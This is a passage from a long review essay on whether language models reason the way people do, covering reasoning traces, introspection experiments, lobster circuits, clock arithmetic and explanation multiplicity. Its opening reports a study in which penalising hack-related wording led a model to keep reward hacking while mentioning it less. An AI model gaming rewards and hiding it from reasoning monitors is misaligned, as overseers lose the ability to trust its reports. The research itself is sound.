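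During the run, words connected with hacking, a measure of how openly the model discussed shortcuts, became 61% less frequent. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

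The model also seems to have become vaguer about the hacks it still mentioned. The share of hacks it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a drop of just over a quarter. If hacking was becoming more common at the same time, the model's failure to mention some hacks cannot account for a 61% fall in the wording. A developer who counted only the words would have thought hacking was disappearing.

Models can also alter their written reasoning without any such training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any other current model on a test of how well models can control that reasoning. The more freely a model can change the text and still solve the problem, the less the text reveals about how the model solves it.

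### Comparing models' text with people's speech

If written reasoning resembles thinking aloud, transcripts might let us compare how models and people reason. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collecting 192,709 pieces of written reasoning, which they call traces. Of these, 169,792 came from 16 text models working on 10,612 problems, and the rest concerned sound and images.

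The researchers drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from research in cognitive science. Some are standards that reasoning should meet throughout, such as logical coherence. Others are ways of controlling one's reasoning, such as choosing a strategy or noticing what one doesn't know. The list also includes ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by position in space, and operations such as working backwards from a goal. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked the passages where each element appeared, using instructions that the researchers had refined with human annotators.

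The models relied heavily on working step by step towards an answer. They used a narrower range of elements on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, although a wider range was more strongly associated with success on the open-ended ones.

Some of the associations are hard to interpret. For example, backtracking went with failure on algorithmic problems, but a model may backtrack because it is already stuck. Kargupta and colleagues were also surprised that logical coherence, which appeared in 91% of traces, had only a weak association with success. Their measure compares how often an element and success occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For an element *e*,

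*P*(success | *e*) / *P*(success) = *P*(*e* | success) / *P*(*e*) ≤ 1 / *P*(*e*)

When *P*(*e*) is 0.91, the ratio cannot exceed 1.1, even if every successful trace is coherent. A low score for coherence is therefore almost inevitable, and does not mean that coherence is unimportant.

An experiment gives better evidence that the form of the text matters. When the researchers prompted models to follow a sequence of elements typical of successful traces, their performance on complex problems improved by up to 66.7%. The models evidently had abilities they did not use without such prompts.

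For the comparison with people, 18 participants thought aloud while solving some of the same problems, producing 54 traces. They could search the web and take notes if they said what they were doing. The comparison used 30 hand-annotated traces. There was more abstraction and conceptual thinking in the human traces and more listing of details in the models'.

One problem is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners. They can't, because the missing squares are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. A participant explained this in 166 tokens and finished with "Okay. So this is it, I think". DeepSeek R1 used 7,632 tokens, miscounting the colours along the diagonal and repeatedly checking itself.

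The two texts differ strikingly, but it is much less certain that the processes behind them do. The annotators recorded that the participant did not check the answer aloud, but the participant may have checked it silently or seen the puzzle before. R1's training rewarded text that led to right answers, and nothing comparable had shaped what the participant said aloud. The 16 text models are also not independent examples of how machines reason, because six of them learned from R1's traces.

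Kargupta and colleagues call the 54 human transcripts "qualitative reference points", and so small a sample can't support much more than that. They also left out commercial models such as Gemini, because those models show only a summary of their reasoning. An edited summary is not directly comparable to a person's unedited speech.

Ericsson and Simon would instead have worked out which intermediate results a proposed procedure should produce, then looked for those in the transcripts. In the chessboard problem, someone who uses the colour argument has to establish that the missing corners are the same colour before reaching the conclusion, while someone who tries out arrangements of dominoes does not. Finding the same intermediate step in a person's and a model's transcripts would be some evidence that they used the same method, particularly if altering that step in the model's text changed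 its answer.

### Planting a thought

In all these studies, researchers have to infer what was going on inside the model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a known concept in a Claude model, in experiments first published in 2025 (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey 2026). He recorded the pattern of activity that the concept produces in the model, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed a planted thought and what the thought was about.

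The model sometimes detected a planted pattern. After Lindsey planted one associated with text in capital letters, the model reported a thought connected with loudness or shouting. It did this before the pattern had visibly affected anything it wrote, so it could not have worked this out by reading its own words. The technology site VentureBeat reports that the models succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions and often invented details about their experience. When Lindsey planted nothing, the best models almost never reported a thought. Macar, Yang and colleagues later found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in similar tests (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*).

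A system that usually misses planted thoughts can still be informative when it reports one. If it detects 20% of them and we cautiously assume a false alarm in 1% of trials without one, a report multiplies the odds that a thought was planted by 0.20/0.01, or 20. The absence of a report multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.99, which lowers them by only about a fifth.

A planted pattern might make the model more likely to use a related word. That could explain how it names the concept, but not why it first reports noticing something. Lindsey checked whether the planted patterns made the model answer yes to everything, and found that they did not make it answer yes to questions whose correct answer was no.

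Noticing a concept and naming it also seem to be partly separate abilities. Large open models can detect that something is unusual without identifying the concept, and then tend to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". People who gave plausible reasons for choosing a detergent may have been guessing in much the same way.

Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles the trick with the photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for choosing it. So the model was apparently comparing the word with a trace of its earlier state, a comparison most of Johansson's participants failed to make. When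 Lindsey falsified that trace, the model's explanation was as unreliable as theirs.

This ability depends on training. Macar and colleagues found detection strongest when a model was playing the assistant that developers train it to be, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the training stages after text prediction. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a much smaller model that was trained to report planted concepts and could then also report some not used in that training. Such training might make a model's reports more useful if someone checks them against states whose content is already known.

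Noticing a concept is also much easier than knowing how one solved a problem. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often know what they are thinking about, but doubted that they know how they get from one thought to the next. A model may likewise report a planted thought about a volcano correctly but be wrong about how it does arithmetic. Claude, for example, describes carrying the one in sums that it actually works out by another method.

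## Looking inside brains and neural networks

Researchers know that Claude's description of carrying the one is wrong because they traced how the model computed the sum. Looking inside a system can settle questions that its answers alone cannot. It can also show how many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Biologists have counted such mechanisms unusually thoroughly, using a model of a few lobster neurons.

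### Twenty million lobster circuits

A small group of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls stomach muscles in lobsters. In its pyloric rhythm, three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order, about every one and a half seconds. A pacemaker fires first and silences two kinds of follower neuron, LP and PY. Each follower fires a burst when it recovers, and LP recovers sooner because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast-acting connection, while PY is inhibited mainly through one whose effect wears off more slowly.

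Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with one pacemaker, one LP neuron, one PY neuron and seven connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how readily various electric currents flowed through the cell's membrane. Four of the connections could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits (5 × 5 × 6 × 5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup>).

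About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, were within the normal range on all 15 features.

The settings of these successful circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak or absent in 99.9% of the circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too. The researchers also picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that were within 10% of it on all 15 features. Even in this closely matched group, most of the connections varied over the full range.

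In many of these 452,516 circuits, LP fires before PY because PY stays inhibited longer, so it would be misleading to call them all different mechanisms. Someone could ignore most of the differences when explaining the order of firing, but would need to know a circuit's settings to predict the effect of a drug that blocks one type of connection, because a connection that is strong in one circuit may be missing from another. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemical signals that alter a lobster's neurons.

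A simulation shows that varied settings could produce the normal rhythm, but it doesn't show that real lobsters vary this much. *Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how animals build their circuits. Earlier experiments provide some direct evidence of variation, as they found that currents in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Later simulations also found wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, circuits with closely matched rhythms still covered over 94% of the allowed range on seven of 15 settings.

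### Two ways to add on a clock face

The successful lobster circuits share a wiring plan and differ mainly in their settings. Small neural networks that learn clock arithmetic seemed for a time to differ from one another more deeply, by using different methods.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network trained on this task and found that it arranged the numbers in circles and added them as angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the clock and reported that networks with a slightly different design used another method, called the pizza.

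Both methods can be worked through for 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30° further round, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The clock method adds the angles to get 450°, which is one full turn and 90° more, so the answer is 3. A network does this with coordinates. If it stores each number as (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), which is how far the point lies towards 12 and towards 3, it can find the coordinates of the sum by multiplying:

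cos(240° + 210°) = cos 240° cos 210° − sin 240° sin 210° = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = sin 240° cos 210° + cos 240° sin 210° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The point (0, 1) is 3 o'clock.

The pizza method averages the two points instead. With 8 at (−0.50, −0.87) and 7 at (−0.87, −0.50), the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies in the direction of 225°. This is half the total of the two angles, so the network doubles it to get 450° and again reaches 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, but their midpoint is on the other side of the clock, at 45°. Doubling that gives 90°, which is the same direction as 450°, so both pairs give the same answer. The midpoints of all the pairs that make 3 lie on one line through the centre, and the method is named after the thin slices on either side of that line.

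The pizza method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the clock, which has no direction.

| Sum | Clock method: total angle | Pizza method: direction of midpoint | Pizza method: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 | 450°, so 3 | 225°, doubled to 450°, so 3 | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 | 240°, so 8 | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 300°, so 10 | None | 0 |

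The networks that Zhong and colleagues studied worked with 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but some pairs came close. For inputs *a* and *b*, the two methods give each possible answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between successive numbers. Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

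A trained network rarely makes the resulting errors, because it arranges the numbers on several circles, in a different order on each. On one circle in the pizza network, each number was 3 places on from the last. This put 0 and 10 30 places apart out of 59, almost exactly opposite each other, and made the extra factor 0.03. On another circle, each number was 17 places on from the last, and the factor for the same pair was 0.93, so the second circle can supply the answer where the first fails.

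To show the difference, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. When three circles remained, the pizza network was right 91.4% of the time and the clock network 100%. In the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores produced by a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

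In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, 8 + 7 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 0 (the 12 on a clock face), 3, 6 or 9. The sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 3, the only number on both lists.

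Because 59 is prime, a network cannot divide the problem up exactly. In McCracken and colleagues' account, each circle instead gives high scores to a set of numbers close to the answer in its own ordering, and only the right answer scores high on every circle. Suppose a network adds up the clock scores from three circles on which successive numbers are 3, 17 and 44 places apart. The right answer scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 3. The next number up scores 0.95 on the first circle but −0.24 and −0.03 on the others, for a total of 0.69. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

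In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined all the neurons that belonged to one circle together, instead of one at a time. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and a pizza, the early activity formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. They found the same similarity across hundreds of networks they trained themselves. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

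This weakens the best-known example of networks learning unrelated methods for one task. But it doesn't explain why only one of the two networks failed on nearly opposite pairs when Zhong and colleagues reduced it to a single circle. Networks that begin a computation in the same way may still finish it differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that their analysis covers only clock arithmetic.

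### Testing an explanation by changing the parts

Zhong and colleagues learned more from removing circles than from the intact networks' answers, which were nearly all correct. Changing part of a system to see what happens to the rest is called intervention, and it is the main way to test a hypothesis about a mechanism.

Altering a system's activity is necessary because that activity can carry information the system does not use. An observer might be able to estimate from a cash register's warmth how long it had been adding, but the register doesn't use its warmth to add. Similarly, a researcher who can read a sum's last digit from a network's activity hasn't yet shown that this activity helps to produce the answer. To test whether it does, the researcher has to predict how altering the activity would change the output if the network uses it, make the alteration, and compare the result with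 the effect of altering other parts chosen at random.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with activity that represented California in a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Because substituting a different state led to that state's capital, the test showed what the Texas activity contributed, whereas removing the activity could have shown only that it mattered.

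*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that removing neurons can be misleading, because a model may need neurons that don't supply the answer. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The neurons were almost equally active whatever the country, so they could not have been supplying its capital.

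Removing a part can also make it seem less important than it is. Yavuz cites earlier studies in which researchers disabled the components of a language model that normally performed a task, and other components took over. A small effect from removing a part therefore doesn't show that the part was unused before.

### How language models add

The networks in the clock arithmetic studies learned only that task, but a language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, so it is less likely to develop one tidy method.

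Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. To find which components mattered, they gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the important components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were mainly responsible for producing the answer.

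Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made the model more likely to give an answer in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics", a set of rough rules that work well together.

Rough rules can together produce an exact answer if they are rough in different ways. For 226 − 68, a rule that the answer is between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possibilities. Adding a rule that it ends in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule that it is between 140 and 160 leaves only 158. In the model, each rule raises the scores of some answers rather than strictly excluding the others, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

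If this account is right, disabling the neurons that follow a rule should mainly affect the problems to which that rule applies. Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed a given rule and found that accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. They also identified the rules that applied to a particular problem and disabled the neurons that followed them, which reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons that followed other rules. This is better evidence for the account than the patterns in the neurons' activity, because the researchers used the rules to predict which problems the model would start getting wrong.

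The main weakness, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose the types of rule themselves. A network might divide up the problem in a way that doesn't match any rule a person would think of. The contrast between heuristics and an algorithm is also less sharp than the title of their paper suggests. McCracken and colleagues' method for clock arithmetic also combines several rough indications of the answer, and they call it an algorithm. A clearer difference is that column addition works for numbers of any length, while a rule about answers between 150 and 180 is useless for longer numbers.

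Lindsey and colleagues found a similar but tidier arrangement when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". Another path computed the last digit, which had to be 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works whenever the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, so the first path can be quite inaccurate.

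When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. People's accounts of their own reasoning are also unreliable, so the model's false account is not by itself evidence that its mechanism is unlike a human's.

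The part that combines 6 and 9 was active not only in arithmetic problems but also in tables of astronomical measurements and references to academic journals. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model seemed to get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" inside the network, its answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model was calculating the year, since a memorised date would not change in that way.

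However, the experiment doesn't rule out carrying. Column addition also relies on the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and 9 + 9 produces a carry just as 6 + 9 does, so both methods would give 1998. The evidence against carrying comes from the separate path that estimates size. A sharper test would replace "6 + 9" with "1 + 2" while the model adds 36 and 59. The answer should be 83 if the model carries, because the carry would disappear, and 93 if it combines a last digit with an estimate near 92.

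The tracing method also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues traced an imperfect but more interpretable copy of the network, then checked their conclusions by intervening in the original. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a corkscrew shape, and proposed that the models add using the clock method. This may partly agree with the other accounts, since a position on a helix combines a height, which could give a number's rough size, with an angle, which could give its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues think such repeating patterns are only part of a more complex mechanism.

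*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) examines how models handle carrying in addition. A model usually writes the leftmost digits of an answer first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the right. The paper concludes that the models tested looked only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. A model that looks only at the tens can't tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. The models failed on problems of this kind, as one-digit lookahead would predict.

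Not all networks of this type have this limitation. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), a small network trained only on addition developed separate circuits for the difficult cases, such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry passes through every digit.

These studies found that the models use methods other than column addition. But an adult who adds 36 and 59 in their head may not use column addition either. They might add 36 and 60, then subtract 1. The comparison also depends on the conditions, since the models had to answer at once, without writing anything down, and most of them received several digits as one token. All these models are well behind current ones, so the results are evidence of what training can produce but don't describe how today's models add.

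### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce exactly the same output and are small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. Running it on every point produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. The researchers could also map each neuron's activity across the picture to see how the network built up its output.

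One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers converted this network into a standard layered form without changing what it computed, then used ordinary training to make another network draw the same skull.

The networks were organised very differently inside. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as fractured, because information about one thing is split between separate parts that do the same job, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. The bred network came closer to having a single part handle each feature, so that one part could change without disturbing the others.

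A symmetrical face shows why this could matter. One network might use only a point's distance from the centre line, whichever side it is on, so both eyes come from the same calculation. Another might calculate each eye separately and happen to make them match. The two pictures are identical, but changing a weight to enlarge an eye would enlarge both eyes in the first picture and only one in the second. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights in their networks, the bred networks were far better at producing meaningful variations on the picture.

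*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything an observer records and still respond differently when someone alters them. Training repeatedly alters a network, so this difference could affect what the network learns next. If a model used separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned in one subject would not carry over to the other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the problem would be worst on unfamiliar material, where a network has few examples and must rely most on general principles.

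Kumar and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about large models, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Besides being trained differently, the bred network developed through many intermediate pictures, whereas the other had to match one fixed target from the start. They say that the usual training algorithm may not be the cause, and that using it to pursue novelty, for instance, might give better results.

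Some of Lindsey and colleagues' findings are evidence against fracture in language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same part to add 6 and 9 in plain sums, astronomical tables and journal references. It also shared more of its features between English, French and Chinese than a smaller model did. These examples show that ordinary training can produce parts that a model reuses widely. They don't show that the whole model is well organised, and the researchers chose cases in which their method had worked.

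### Several explanations for one network

Researchers who examine a network directly still have to decide which parts matter and what those parts do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or". This function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one input is 1.

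The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that might perform the task on its own. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

One source of this variety is the choice of which activity levels count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of the two inputs, so that it is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts anything above 0 as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1. If only 2 counts as "on", it computes whether both are. The neuron does the same thing in either case, but the two readings give it different roles in an explanation.

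Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started with a procedure, looked for parts of the network that matched its steps, and checked each match by intervention. If changing a step in the procedure changes its answer, changing the corresponding neurons should change the network's answer in the same way. "Exclusive or" can be computed by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. They tested two candidate procedures and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

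The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had fewer parts to spare for each one.

Some of these explanations compete only because researchers test which parts are sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone gives the right output. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help, because A and B are equally small, but intervening does. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher forces A to 0. If the mechanism were A alone, the output would become 0, but it stays at 1 because of B. Only an explanation that includes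 both components predicts the results of all such changes.

Asking how the whole system responds to changes is often better than looking for a part that can do the job alone. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out. But more than one procedure matched the network in their own intervention tests. Which interventions researchers make and which matches they allow therefore matter as much as whether they intervene at all.

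A result from a network with six hidden neurons may not apply to a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the problem should be expected in large models. Its proof relies on an assumption about how parts of a network combine. If each connection adds its own contribution to the output, different sets of connections can have nearly the same total. Twenty connections can form about a million sets. If the totals lie between 0 and 100, and a difference of less than 0.01 does not affect the answer, there are only about 10,000 distinguishable totals, so on average about 100 sets share each one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

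Yavuz tested whether changing a few neurons could change individual answers in three small language models. The study followed up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To reach Scar, the model first has to identify the film's main character, Simba. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps like this, and used the 10 or 11 that each model could reliably answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model answered only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the answer to the first step, while making the same change to 12 random neurons never did.

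Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For many questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
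| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's preference for the right answer was weak. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a weak preference, but for only 4 of the 13 with a strong one. This makes sense, since a weak preference takes less to change. But Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new questions.

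Results also vary with the choice of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers have to make when they look for circuits, and concluded that the evidence for particular circuits does not survive such changes. Anyone who claims that certain neurons are *the* mechanism behind an answer should therefore check that other reasonable methods pick out the same ones.

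Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same system. An explanation is arguably good enough if it lets people predict and control the system, even if others would do so equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Judging explanations this way is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop a model making a certain error. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model reasons as people do, because one explanation might resemble human reasoning and another might not.

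How serious the problem is depends on what the explanations disagree about. *Explanation Multiplicity* describes a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. If two researchers name different neurons but agree that a model identifies Simba before Scar, they agree about the steps of its reasoning. In Méloux and colleagues' small network, the explanations disagreed about the steps as well.

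## How alike two mechanisms must be to count as the same reasoning

Even if researchers agreed on every step a model takes to reach an answer, they would still have to decide which steps must match a person's for the model to count as reasoning the way people do. They would also have to decide which person to compare the model with, because people solve the same problem in different ways.

### How much people differ

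By the 1980s, psychologists widely accepted that children in their first two years of school add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". This is called the min strategy because the child counts up by the smaller (minimum) number. If children always use it, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America had found this pattern.

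Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes an earlier study in which he also asked children how they had solved each problem. They reported five strategies, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. Yet when Siegler averaged the times from all trials, he got the usual straight line.

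A mixture of strategies can easily produce such a line. Suppose that on every problem a child counts up half the time, taking 1 second plus another second for each count, and otherwise remembers the answer, which takes 2 seconds. If the smaller number is *n*, the average time in seconds is

½(1 + *n*) + ½ × 2 = 1.5 + 0.5*n*

This rises in a straight line with *n*, although the child counted up only half the time.

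The timings supported the children's reports. The min strategy accounted for 86% of the variation in times on trials where they reported using it, but for less than 40% where they reported any other strategy. But in a later study of four- and five-year-olds, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

Adults differ in a similar way when they solve syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "Some artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists". *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) describes a 1995 study in which Marilyn Ford asked 20 people at Stanford University to think aloud as they drew conclusions from 27 pairs of premises. Eight of them worked with words, and would replace "bakers" in the first premise with "chemists" to get "Some artists are chemists". Another group used circles. The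 bakers' circle lies inside the chemists' circle, so any circle that overlaps the bakers', as the artists' does, must also overlap the chemists'.

The division between verbal and spatial reasoners was not exact, since at least four of Ford's participants also reasoned about individuals, such as two imaginary historians who were both weavers. But Bacon, Handley and Newstead (2003), in *Individual differences in strategies for syllogistic reasoning*, also found verbal and spatial reasoners. Unlike Ford, they found few differences between the two groups in accuracy or in the conclusions people drew. On these results, the groups are close to weakly equivalent, so someone who saw only their answers could easily think they all reasoned alike.

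Psychologists do not yet have a satisfactory account of how people solve syllogisms. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird compared 12 theories with the results of six experiments and found none adequate. Anyone who claims that a language model solves syllogisms the way people do therefore needs to specify which people they mean and which theory of human reasoning they are using.

Variation among people also limits how strict the standard can be. If reasoning alike meant following exactly the same steps, a child who remembers 3 + 6 would not reason like a child who counts, or even like the same child on a day when she counts. But if the right answers were enough, the table of 10,000 sums would count as adding the way people do. A useful standard has to require more than the right answers but less than identical steps.

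### Choosing a level of detail

One person adds 36 and 59 in columns. Another adds 36 and 60, then subtracts 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. All three get 95, but whether any two of them add in the same way depends on how we describe what they do.

| What we compare | The person who adds in columns and the person who rounds | The person who rounds and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
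|---|---|---|
| The answer | Same | Same |
| The general approach | Same: both solve easier problems and combine the results | Same: both solve easier problems and combine the results |
| The intermediate results | Different: "15, carry 1" and "96" | Different: "96" and "near 92, ends in 5" |
| The physical parts | Same: neurons | Different: neurons and computer chips |

More detail does not always reveal more differences. The two people differ in their intermediate results, but their brains are made of the same kinds of cells. Only a comparison of physical parts groups the two people together without Claude.

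The choice of level also affects how we interpret a failure. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Pi and colleagues of language models that failed Ullman's altered stories, such as the one about popcorn in a transparent bag. Many errors arose because the models did not work out that a person can see into a transparent bag, and stating this explicitly corrected many of them. The models clearly differed from people in their overall ability to predict what someone will think. But if we divide that ability into knowledge of beliefs and knowledge of bags, the difference may lie mainly in what the models knew about bags.

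The appropriate level depends on what someone wants to infer. A teacher who wants to predict which sums a child will be slow at needs to know whether the child counts or remembers the answers, but doesn't need to know anything about neurons. A surgeon operating on the child's brain does need to know about neurons. Saying that a model reasons the way people do suggests that some of what we know about people also holds for the model, but the claim is vague unless the speaker specifies which things.

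### Multiple realisation and its critics

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how often different mechanisms carry out the same mental function. In 1967, Hilary Putnam used this possibility to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. A mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but their brains are very different. If hunger corresponds to different physical states in the two animals, it cannot be identical with either state. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974. Economists can state laws about money, although a coin, a banknote and a signature on a cheque have no interesting physical property in common. Psychologists might likewise find laws of reasoning that hold whatever the reasoner is made of, even if it is a computer.

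William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that this argument describes minds broadly but brains in detail. An octopus and a person are both hungry in a broad sense, but they look for different food in different ways. Their hunger looks less alike if we describe it in as much detail as their brains, and their brains look more alike if we describe them as broadly as hunger. Neuroscientists often describe brains this broadly when they identify corresponding areas in different species and use research on monkeys to understand human vision. Bechtel and Mundale concluded that much of the apparent evidence for multiple realisation disappears once we describe minds and brains at the same level of detail.

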